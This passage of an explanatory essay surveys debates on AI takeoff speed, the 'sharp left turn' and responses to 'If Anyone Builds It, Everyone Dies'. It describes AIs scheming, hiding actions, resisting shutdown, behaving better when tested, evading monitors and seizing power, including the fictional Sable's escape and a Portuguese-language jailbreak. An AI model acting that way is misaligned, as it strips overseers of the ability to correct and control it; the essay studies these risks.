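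Extra time would also let researchers find out what goes wrong in weaker systems and fix it. Yudkowsky objects that a small change in ability can produce a large change in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to behave well, because it expects people to catch it, but it loses that reason once it is sure it can hide everything. Developers might watch its skills improve steadily and see nothing to correct until it was too late. The incidents of 2026 count partly against this, since those AIs did misbehave and people noticed, but more capable AIs might be more careful. The extra time would not necessarily be long either, since even Christiano expected only a few years.

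During those years, AI could do useful work on alignment. But the same systems would also speed up research that makes AI more powerful, and they might be better at that. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. Checking whether an AI has safe goals is much harder, so alignment could fall behind even in a gradual takeoff.

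Developers have a commercial reason to work on some alignment problems. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, suggests that AI's poor alignment and poor reasoning about what is true already limit how much it helps engineers. These faults could become the main obstacle to automating engineers' work. If so, companies would have to fix at least some of them to speed up that automation, but they might fix only the ones that slow their engineers down.

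The hope that power will stay spread across many AI systems depends on developers advancing at similar speeds. If several have comparable AIs, none can easily overpower the others, and aligned AIs can help contain misaligned ones. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that once progress accelerates, a small lead in technical skill could become a large lead in power. Having many AIs also offers little protection if most are misaligned, because an aligned AI would then have to compete with rivals that ignore safety. In a fast takeoff, by contrast, the first aligned AI might be able to stop any dangerous rival from appearing.

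These arguments are about how well people could deal with misalignment, but the danger of misalignment may not depend on speed at all. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a later conversation in the same exchange, Christiano called his basic reason for worrying about alignment "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed". He added that the chance of a fast takeoff makes it more useful to prepare in advance. On this view, a slow takeoff makes the problem more likely to be solved but doesn't remove it.

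### Estimates of the speed

Davidson estimated the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" developers need to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train one that can do 20% of them. Effective compute is algorithm quality multiplied by computing power per dollar and by dollars spent on the largest training run. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he found anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

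His simple estimate assumed that AI would not help with the research and that effective compute would roughly triple each year, so growing 10,000-fold would take about eight years. A fuller simulation of human investment raised the estimate to 12 years, but letting AI automate more and more of the research cut it to about five. When he allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median fell to about three. He personally gave a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than about four months and a 10% chance that it would last more than 20 years.

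The speed-up from 12 years to five comes from AI contributing to its own improvement. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written in 2025 for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Davidson examined whether this feedback could let AI improve its own software faster and faster. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from their estimates that past software progress does not accelerate by itself, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Acceleration requires another source of feedback, such as AI doing the research.

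Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong that feedback has to be. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stop growing. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than one:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

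They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many AI benchmarks on one scale. From past trends, they estimate the return to research at about 1, which means that research effort has to double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same pace. They estimate the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to accelerate, the effect of capability on research effort must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive. At exactly that threshold, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is just enough to maintain the pace.

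The actual gain per point is probably lower. Anthropic's best Claude model gained 16 points between February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain comes to about 9% a point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half, and progress slows down unless companies keep adding people and chips. In a 2026 paper from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so an average over 16 points may understate the latest value. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note on the paper, *Economics of recursive self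 improvement*, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

Such an acceleration might happen without an economic takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The feedback requires only narrow capabilities, and they think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and software while messier work hardly changed. The acceleration might also stall. If a program already uses its chips at half their potential, AI can at most double its efficiency, and if AI speeds up only one of two necessary steps, the other soon limits the overall speed. Experiments could be another bottleneck. By one estimate, they took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024.

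Tests of AI as an independent researcher have given mixed results. METR had six AI models work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% improvement took them about 16 hours of work. The AI models started from a highly optimised version and could each spend up to $10,000, but they made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

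Forecasters now often date takeoff by what happens inside AI companies. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its estimates of the date were similar whether it used the length of coding tasks AI can complete, AI companies' revenue, or how much AI speeds up engineers.

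In the third method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes engineers twice as fast and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. He assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

The same update made the group's forecasts of what follows somewhat slower. Its model now includes the time developers need to train a new AI before they benefit from better algorithms, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. The group also judged that AI was advancing at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. All its forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so regulation or deliberate caution could delay every milestone without showing the model was wrong about the technology.

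## Sharp capability generalization

Measures of economic takeoff describe AI's effect on the whole world, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about a change inside a single system. They expect an AI's abilities to extend at some point to many fields its developers never trained it for, while the training that kept it safe stops working. Soares called this the "sharp left turn" in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022).

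### Soares's argument

Soares begins by predicting that some team will build an AI that works so well outside its training that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and can threaten the whole world more or less on its own. The AI would not need to be trained for its most dangerous feats, just as humans reached the Moon even though evolution never selected them for building rockets.

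He thinks abilities spread this way because good reasoning is much the same in every field. Learning to play games, write programs and predict the results of experiments teaches an AI the same lessons about forming accurate beliefs and making plans that work. He compares these lessons to the rules of arithmetic, which hold whatever people are counting. Once an AI has learned enough of these lessons, it can apply them to new fields.

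Nothing similar pulls the AI towards the right goals, since almost any goal is compatible with good reasoning. Yudkowsky makes the same point about feedback. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but it can't correct a wrong goal if the AI behaves perfectly in every training situation, as it may.

Greater ability can also undo safety training that seemed to work. Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft and answers moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes capable enough to see that a shutdown would stop it from achieving its goals, whatever they are. Soares expects those goals to override its habit of accepting shutdown.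 If training had also stopped the AI from thinking wishfully, that effect would last, because accurate beliefs help with any goal.

In the last step of the argument, people fail to intervene. Soares expects an AI's abilities to leap forward and its alignment to fail "in the same stroke", which would leave developers little chance to catch and correct a very capable AI as it starts to go wrong. He also expects most people to stay unconvinced until it is too late, because he thinks most of the early evidence has already appeared without persuading them.

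None of this requires an AI that rewrites its own code. Humans can't redesign their brains, yet they far outperform other animals. Soares is pessimistic because he thinks almost nobody is working on this part of alignment, not because he thinks alignment is an unusually hard scientific problem. He admits that he mostly states his position in the essay rather than arguing for it.

### Which claims need a sudden change

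Some versions of the idea don't involve a sudden event, despite the name. The definition on the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page doesn't mention speed. Later in 2022, a group of alignment researchers split the argument into three main claims and two optional ones, which makes it easier to see which claims involve suddenness.

| Claim | Does it need a sudden change? |
|---|---|
| 1. An AI's capabilities generalize to many domains without special training in each | No |
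| 1a (optional). Capabilities in different domains generalize at the same time | No, they could all rise together over years |
| 1b (optional). They generalize in a single jump | Yes |
| 2. Alignment techniques that used to work stop working | No, they could fail at a level that AI reaches gradually |
| 3. People can't prevent the change or align the AI during it | Only if they fail because it happens too fast to notice |

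Claim 3 could come true in two ways. People might not notice the change, either because it is too fast or because they aren't paying attention. Or they might notice it but fail to solve the problem in time. The second way requires only that AI advance faster than alignment research, which could happen over several years.

*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a jump in capability. An AI that does important new science has to learn new facts and skills as it works, so its abilities keep changing after training, and it keeps meeting situations that its training didn't cover.

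A jump could also happen while every separate skill improves smoothly. Suppose an AI gets steadily better at programming, persuasion and planning, but doesn't understand that it is an AI or how its developers test it. Once it works this out, it can combine all its skills and use them much more effectively. A better memory could have a similar effect, because an AI that kept useful notes could build on its own discoveries without waiting for developers to retrain it.

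Someone can reject sudden jumps in capability and still expect a catastrophe, which might only require that an AI's abilities generalize far and that people fail to intervene. One important failure of existing alignment techniques, such as missing a well-hidden deception, could be enough even if other techniques still worked.

### How it differs from economic takeoff

The economy can grow slowly while an AI becomes general suddenly, and the reverse is also possible. The table below uses the growth rate of world output in the years before AI becomes fully general. Christiano's test of four-year and one-year doublings would not separate the two as clearly, because output might rise sharply after a sudden gain in generality, and the takeoff would then count as fast.

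| | AI becomes general gradually | AI becomes general suddenly |
|---|---|---|
| Output grows slowly | Over ten years, one AI learns bookkeeping, then contract law, then laboratory work. Developers can repeat their tests at each step. | A new training method produces an AI that can teach itself any field within months, while output grows 3% a year. Past tests cover only much weaker systems. |
| Output grows fast | In one year, 300 separate AIs each raise output in a different industry by 20%. Each test has to cover only one job, but developers must test 300 systems. | During the same boom, one AI learns to do the work of all 300. Past tests cover only narrow systems, and firms already depend on AI. |

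Suppose a company trains its AI to stop work whenever a person tells it to. If the AI spends ten years moving from bookkeeping to laboratory work, the company can test this habit in every new job. It might find that the AI ignores the order when stopping would ruin an experiment. An AI at that stage can't do much harm or hide the problem well, so the company can retrain it and test it again. Testing could still fail later if the AI learned to recognise tests, but the company would learn something about the next system from each round.

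If a new training method suddenly produces a general AI before AI has sped up the economy, the company has much less evidence to rely on, all of it from systems that couldn't have prevented a shutdown if they had tried. The public would also have had no warning from unusual growth or mass layoffs. The company would need a safety method it had good reason to trust before it built the system, so researchers would have to develop that method while the technology still looked unimpressive.

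The 300 narrow systems produce much faster growth. If their industries make up the whole economy, output rises by 20% in a year instead of the usual 3%. But the AI that designs engines can't run a bank, so an AI that refused to stop would probably do damage in only one industry. Developers might still not have enough staff to test 300 systems properly, and they might overlook how the systems affect one another.

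If one AI then learns to do all 300 jobs, people can learn little about it from those tests. They have had a warning, and they have narrow AIs to help with research, which they would lack in a slow economy. But they have less time, and stopping the AI could disrupt businesses that rely on it. How useful tests are depends most on whether the next system resembles the last one. Economic speed mostly affects how many tests people can run and how worried they are when they run them.

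### The evolution analogy

Soares's main evidence for a jump in capabilities is the human species. Natural selection had improved animals only gradually, and then one species began building machines that beat every animal for speed, altitude and carrying capacity. Soares uses this to answer an objection much like Christiano's, that a larger organisation would already have a slightly weaker AI and could stop a small team's AI from taking control of the future.

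Like Yudkowsky, he uses humans as an example of alignment failing. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, which spread their genes well enough in their environment. Modern humans use condoms even though they understand how genes spread.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. What an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes reach the next generation. Human culture removed this bottleneck. Pope estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge would build up roughly 100,000 times faster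 than genetic change.

AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, and each new model gets much more than the last, so there is no billionfold loss of learning for an AI to recover. Pope says that to repeat what happened in evolution, developers would have to build a learner billions of times more powerful than the process training it, give it a reward that left out human values, and let it run unsupervised.

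He also rejects the comparison about goals. Modern humans grew up and learned their habits in different surroundings from the ancient humans whose behavior served genetic fitness. In machine-learning terms, they are a separate training run, not the same model moved to a new setting, so their behavior is little evidence of how an AI trained in one setting will behave in another.

Pope still thinks takeoff could be fast. AIs might speed up AI research, or gather their own data in a field such as bioengineering far faster than human scientists do. But he expects an AI to need new data for each new field, so its abilities wouldn't suddenly extend to all of them. Of the four cases above, his view is closest to fast growth with gradual generality.

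Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this sets too strict a standard. People often reason from similar past cases, and they would have few left if they had to ignore every case whose cause they understood and didn't find in AI. Pope answered that evolution and AI training have such different causes that no lesson carries over. He compared evolution to a car maker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, from which other car makers learn nothing about their own cars.

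A commenter on Pope's post pointed to a second leap in human ability, which came with farming and complex societies, long after culture began. Removing one bottleneck may explain the first leap, but it is less clear what explains the second.

Some critics think training an AI is more like breeding animals, because developers choose the situations it learns from. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops this comparison, which Christiano also favoured. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that today's AIs first learn from a vast amount of human writing. They acquire concepts such as honesty early, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives, although an AI can understand honesty without being honest.

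Pope's objection greatly weakens the use of human evolution to forecast how sudden an AI's gains will be. It weakens Soares's underlying reasons less, because they don't depend on the human example. Good reasoning might still work in every field, and training might still correct false beliefs better than it corrects wrong goals.

### A different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he gives other reasons to expect a sharp left turn. He says open-ended progress requires producing new ideas, telling good ones from bad, and continually building on the good ones. Pope's account of culture mostly covers how people pass ideas on.

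Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics without receiving new data, because they can judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense. AI can do something similar when a program checks every answer, as in chess or formal proofs. But no program can reliably check ideas in law, military strategy or business.

In January 2025, Byrnes judged that no public AI model could do all of this by itself to any significant degree. People still chose which ideas to keep and trained them into the next model. Newer models may have come closer. He thinks an AI with the full ability could keep learning in any field after its release, and that its discoveries would give it options its developers had never considered.

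One commenter replied that AI improves fairly smoothly as developers add computing power. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, safety methods that work on one should also work on the next. Byrnes answered that learning by oneself is separate from scale. Humans have much the same brains as they had 100,000 years ago, but in that time they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. He expects the change in AI to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, but thinks people will waste that time.

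To show what could go wrong, he replaces natural selection with an imaginary designer called Ev. She gives humans drives such as hunger and an aversion to pain, checks that they reproduce well in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and leaves them alone until 2025. By then they have invented birth control, video games and drugs that suppress appetite. They still have the drives she chose, but she didn't foresee these ways of satisfying or changing them.

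Some writers think Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans haven't died out and most still want children. Byrnes replies that this depends on what she wanted, and that AI developers might be surprised in the same way. In *Foom & Doom 2* he is somewhat more hopeful than Yudkowsky, because natural selection could shape human desires only through the drives it produced, while developers could design an AI's drives directly. But he thinks nobody yet knows which drives would be safe.

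In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes argues for a very sharp change. He doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence. He expects researchers to find a different algorithm that learns more like the human brain. Language models gain abilities quickly by imitating human writing, but a brain-like AI would have to work things out from scratch, so it would look unimpressive until late in its development. By the time it was clearly useful, most of the hard research would be done. He compares it to AlphaZero. Researchers needed a lot of work to get it to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it far better.

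Byrnes puts the remaining work at 0 to 30 person-years, compared with millions in *AI 2027*, and the remaining time at two years or less. Training the AI from nothing to adult human level might take a couple of weeks on hardware comparable to one gaming graphics chip. Since earlier versions would do little that language models couldn't, developers might never release one, and superintelligence could appear in an economy much like today's. This would combine slow economic growth with sudden generality. Byrnes thinks the AI might also speed up research on itself, but the change would be sharp even if it didn't.

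Such an AI would be hard to test even after it existed. It might fail a test of some dangerous skill and then learn the skill a month later. Checking a sample of its work wouldn't help much either. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that has spent six months planning a company. Its decisions would depend on everything it had learned in that time, so a weaker AI couldn't judge any single decision without redoing much of the work.

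One objection is that someone would have found such a powerful algorithm by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much profit at stake, but points out that even wheels on suitcases came surprisingly late. His best evidence is the brain, which proves that an efficient, general learning algorithm is possible. Researchers might still need more than 30 person-years to get from a useful version to superintelligence, and Byrnes offers that figure as a guess.

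His conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that language models will fall short, which he states but doesn't defend. He estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety, governance and alignment see language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. For many of them, this assumption is probably a crux for whether a sharp change is likely.

### Does trained behaviour carry over?

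Some researchers expect alignment to generalize further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one. If an AI learned human preferences in this way, those preferences could guide it even where nobody yet knew what was possible. Byrnes accepts that this could work for an AI with firm motives, but he doubts that its motives would stay firm as it repeatedly changed its understanding of the world.

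Pope suggested a way to test part of the disagreement. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, including better rules for scaling models and new designs for processing text. Researchers could pick one of each at random and measure whether the advance made the technique less effective. Pope had not run these tests, but he expected most techniques to keep working with some ordinary engineering. The main exception was tools for reading a model's internal workings, because they depend on its design. He was also more worried about AIs that repeatedly refine their own training data, because data affects a model's values more than the model's design does.

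In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined the related question of whether safety training carries over to new tasks. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how they trained OpenAI's o3 model to consider written principles against deception before it acted. They then gave it 26 evaluations that differed from its training and counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% before the training to 0.4% after it.

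The training carried over to most of the new situations. However, the model often recognised that it was being tested, and the study found that this awareness made covert actions less common. Part of the improvement may have come from the model behaving better when it suspected it was being watched.

The experiment also changed the tasks without making the model much more capable, while Soares predicts a failure when capability rises sharply. Byrnes argues that results from systems that haven't gone through such a rise can't settle what happens afterwards. Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him. He could change his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence better, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he couldn't say exactly which levels.

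Failures of safety training would be easier to interpret than successes. If the training kept failing whenever models became a little more capable, Pope's expectation would be wrong whether or not a sharp left turn ever came. If it kept working, that would be good evidence that alignment survives the kinds of gradual improvement people had tested, but much weaker evidence about an AI that had begun to learn by itself in every field.

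## Does the pessimists' case need a fast takeoff?

A reader commenting on the 2021 takeoff dialogue asked why the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano mattered. Both seemed to think alignment was very hard, so they apparently disagreed only about what the world would look like shortly before the end. The reader thought this might matter to an investor, but that Christiano would be doing much the same research even if Yudkowsky was right.

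Another reader answered that takeoff speed affects what humanity has to do to survive. In the world Yudkowsky expects, there is less room for trial and error, and one organisation could get far ahead while the rest paid no attention, so small groups would matter more and governments less. Secrecy would also matter more, because rivals would be less likely to make the same discovery at about the same time. On this view, takeoff speed changes how hard alignment is in practice, even if a misaligned AI is just as dangerous either way.

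In the dialogue, Christiano and colleagues compared AI with bioengineering. Christiano thought that wiping out humanity with a disease would take deliberate and fairly competent malice, whereas AI with the wrong goals is dangerous unless people deliberately try to prevent it. This argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Yudkowsky traced "a whole lot of threat" to the idea that AI "hits harder, faster, gets too strong to be adjusted". His point is partly about speed, but an AI could also become too strong to adjust over twenty years.

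The question came up again in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED). Clara Collier's review for Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, argued that it is very hard to believe in certain doom without "some radical discontinuity" in AI progress. It also reported that Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version, denied that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff. Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Collier and Harms disagree largely about what follows from having only one critical try.

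### The critical-try argument

The argument has three premises:

1. At some point, developers will run the first AI system able to cause irreversible disaster if it is misaligned.
2. What they have learned from weaker systems won't carry over well enough to ensure that this one is aligned.
3. If it is misaligned, nobody will be able to correct it afterwards.

If all three premises are true, developers will be relying partly on luck when a mistake would be fatal. They could still succeed, because people sometimes get an easy problem right the first time. To conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain, pessimists also have to show that alignment is hard. None of the premises is about takeoff speed, but speed affects how likely they are to be true.

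| Premise | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| There is a first dangerous system | True, and it may be far more capable than it needs to be | True, but it may be only just capable enough, and people may not know which system it is |
| Evidence from weaker systems falls short | Likely, because researchers have little time to gather it and the systems may be very different | Less likely, because researchers have more of it, from more similar systems |
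| Nobody can correct the system afterwards | Very likely | Likely if it takes over, but people and other AIs have a better chance of stopping it first |

If AI ever becomes able to take over the world, some system will be the first with that ability, even if progress is gradual. But in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier objected that no particular level of intelligence makes an AI able to take over, because its chances also depend on what people and other AIs do to stop it. She expects a wide range of systems that exceed human experts but couldn't overthrow humanity alone. Biologists she consulted doubted that an AI could do the kind of bioengineering in MIRI's stories without many slow experiments.

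In a slow takeoff, AIs might gain the ability to take over gradually. Suppose three successive AIs each tried to seize power, with a 1%, 5% and 20% chance of success. There would be about a 75% chance that all three failed (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.8), and researchers could learn from three real attempts. In a fast takeoff, the first AI to try might already have a 95% chance of succeeding.

Patient AIs wouldn't give researchers failed takeover attempts to study. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs, "all waiting against a calculated day" when rebellion would succeed. But Harms points out in *Max Harms's Shortform* that humans or future AIs are likely to replace an AI that doesn't try to take over. An AI that expected this might attempt a takeover even at poor odds. Whether a slow takeoff would produce failed attempts therefore depends on how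 AIs weigh the risk of failing against the risk of being replaced.

### Learning before the critical try

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano accepts only the first claim. He points to things researchers can already study, such as simple models of alignment failures and standards for understanding AI systems that they can't yet meet. He thinks that because nothing forces them to succeed before someone builds powerful AI, the problem is vastly harder for institutions but not much harder as science.

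Harms separates the two claims similarly. Suppose astronomers detect an asteroid so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, all of it relevant, but they still get only one attempt. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would call present alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant. This position avoids Christiano's charge only if pessimists give a separate reason to think the work will be insufficient.

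Harms offers a reason that doesn't require a jump in ability. An AI that has no chance of taking over has little reason to plan a takeover. It may start to scheme only when it could succeed, so the first dangerous AI might also be the first to behave dangerously. Harms thinks it is hard to predict whether this will happen.

Safety researcher Buck Shlegeris pressed Yudkowsky on this point in an exchange quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*. If the crucial problems appear only in AIs that can take over, it matters whether researchers could have found them in weaker models by looking harder. For example, they might give a weak AI a fake chance to seize power and watch what it does. One commenter expects this to fail because a convincing fake would be hard to build and a scheming AI could behave well whenever it suspected a test.

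The incidents of 2026 count against the strongest version of Harms's argument, because those agents misbehaved even though they could not take over the world. But a remedy developed for those agents might not work on a system with a real chance of taking power.

### Correcting a system that can take over

Once a misaligned AI has permanently taken over, nobody can correct it, however slowly it became powerful. But a slightly misaligned AI might not take over. Harms had assumed that any AI with a real opportunity to disempower humanity would cause a catastrophe unless its alignment was perfect. He changed his mind after reading the philosopher Will MacAskill's review of the book.

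Harms now thinks there is probably an exception for an AI that is nearly corrigible, meaning it wants to let people correct it. Such an AI might leave people in charge even if it could overpower them, and developers could then fix its remaining faults. They would have more than one try with a dangerous system, as long as they worked slowly and carefully.

He still sees very little chance that AI companies will achieve this without much tighter restrictions and much more competence than they have now. He also recalls the book's reply that any clever scheme for getting several tries has to work the first time.

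Other critics question whether alignment has to be perfect. The post that quotes Shlegeris compares alignment to car safety, which engineers improve step by step without ever declaring it solved. A commenter replied with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed because the rubber seals in one of its boosters had become too cold to hold back hot gas. The example shows that gradual progress can still end in sudden disaster, though not that this is likely.

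### What the book says about sudden change

Yudkowsky and Soares say very little in the book about how fast AI will improve. Collier counted two sentences on fast takeoff in the introduction and complained that they never defend the idea. In the version of her review that Harms answered, she called an intelligence explosion (AIs improving themselves faster and faster, nicknamed FOOM) "load-bearing for everything that follows". She later agreed that her wording had been too extreme, but still thought the argument required "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

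According to Harms, Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the book's takeover story so that it wouldn't depend on an intelligence explosion. In the story, the AI can't improve itself much until well after it has disempowered humanity. In a passage Harms quotes from the online supplement, they also say it is hard to predict whether a single dominant AI will emerge. Harms thinks several AIs could take off in parallel, so a fast takeoff doesn't have to produce a single winner. An intelligence explosion could also follow from continuous progress, as it does in *AI 2027*.

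The story can still look like one of sudden change. A company called Galvanic lets its new AI, Sable, think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable reasons mainly in long strings of numbers rather than in English, and Galvanic can translate them only imperfectly. That night, Sable develops new ways of thinking that its safeguards don't recognise, and it finds a way round its training not to escape. Collier says Sable "wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape, and then takes over the world within months.

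One commenter objected that very little of this is new, since Yudkowsky and Soares mention AI models that as early as 2024 had thought about avoiding retraining. The commenter argued that Sable is just the first model clever enough to make such a plan work, and that any gradual story has to include a first success. Collier answered that if Sable is a radically new kind of AI, the story depends on a discontinuity. If it is only a stronger version of earlier models, what developers learned from those models should help them contain it.

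The commenter answered that safeguards have often failed in ways developers didn't expect. In an example from the book, companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier replied that many other methods have worked and that developers have fixed several of the best-known failures. She thinks this record is a reason to be careful but doesn't show that failure is inevitable.

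Another commenter gave an example of how a safeguard could fail without any jump in an AI's ability. An overseer with no sense of humour reads the AI's thoughts and takes them literally. If the AI starts to use sarcasm, the overseer can miss what it means. This answers part of Collier's dilemma, because a small change can make a safeguard useless. But the same change could happen in a weak AI, where developers would have a chance to notice and repair the damage.

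Other reviewers also found the story abrupt. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares "really do imagine" a single AI becoming dangerous too fast for anyone to notice. Shlegeris's objection in his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), was smaller. He thought Galvanic would have scaled Sable up in steps, if only for practical reasons. But he added that a company as careless as he expects Galvanic to be would probably have fared badly anyway.

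### What has to replace a fast takeoff

MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period, when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He expects this to take months or years, not the days or seconds Yudkowsky had considered in earlier work. During that time, people could align a system slightly weaker than AGI, use its help to align AGI, and continue this way with each new generation. Like Christiano, MacAskill argues against Yudkowsky that people could still learn from this period even if they had only one critical try.

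Shlegeris has a lot of sympathy for the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. He explains that pessimists who give up a fast takeoff need a further premise to conclude that everyone will die. They could argue that the world will still look much as it does now when superintelligence arrives, either because it comes very soon or because weaker AI has little effect. Shlegeris argued this way himself until about 2020, when he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds.

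Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares make a different argument. They allow that superintelligence may be decades away, and that by then powerful AI may be in wide use and researchers much more experienced, but they think everyone would die anyway. Shlegeris says they barely defend this claim in their book. He rejects it because he expects the years before superintelligence to offer many chances to reduce the risk.

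The pessimists' case doesn't need a fast takeoff, but without one it needs a strong claim about how little people would achieve with extra time and help from AI. A reader of Shlegeris's review found this claim more plausible than Shlegeris did. The reader described Shlegeris's hope as going from alchemy to landing on the moon at the first attempt, in about three years and with AI assistance, and called that "moderately crazy". But the reader also wondered whether alignment might be more like flying a blimp, in which case the same help would achieve much more.

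Speed also matters to some moderates. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, MacAskill gave 1% to 40% as an example of a high but not extreme takeover risk. He said that on a podcast he had put the risk of an AI existential catastrophe at 1% to 10%. His best guess is that AI will make three to five years' worth of progress in the first year after it fully automates AI research, although he gives much larger accelerations a 10% to 20% chance. He says this relatively mild forecast may explain much of why he is more optimistic than one of the other moderates he names.

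### What survives gradual progress

Harms checked the book's main claims one by one and found that most of them, including the claim that developers don't know how to give a superintelligence the right goals, don't depend on takeoff speed. Slow progress would give people more time to deal with these problems, but it wouldn't remove them. Shlegeris and Collier are both worried without relying on a fast takeoff. Shlegeris agreed with most of the part of the book that makes these arguments, and Collier says she would accept that the chance of everyone dying is "unacceptably high".

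The claim that there will be only one critical try also holds in a slow takeoff, though people may find it hard to tell when that try has begun. But gradual progress weakens the claim that evidence from less capable systems will be insufficient. MacAskill asks how anyone can be confident of this when researchers may have near-human AI to help them and may gain extra time by controlling AIs they don't trust. A commenter asked in response how anyone can be confident that the work will be sufficient.

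Someone who wants to stop AI development may need only a substantial chance that alignment work will fall short, whereas someone who says that everyone will die has to be nearly certain that it will. Bensinger argued in his reply that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in all the steps that would make a race to superintelligence safe, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book argues for a much stronger claim.

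The book's version of the argument for near certainty fails if progress is gradual. In his later discussion with Collier, Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He also rejected the defence that its title refers only to today's alignment techniques, because the outcome depends on how good the techniques are when someone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky may have other grounds for his confidence, but having only one critical try doesn't justify it on its own.

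Gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety. AI also has to become useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous. If it could overpower people before it could help them much with alignment, researchers wouldn't have that help when they needed it, even if AI's abilities had improved smoothly for years.

Harms thinks the remaining disagreement is largely about competence. He says any plan for AGI should at least give it a simple goal that people understand well, train it in varied and hostile environments, and test it on strange new problems. If it failed those tests, the developers would have to start from scratch. He agrees with MacAskill that careful developers could make an AI somewhat more reliable in new situations, but he predicts that the company that builds the first AGI won't make this a priority.

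## How well society would respond

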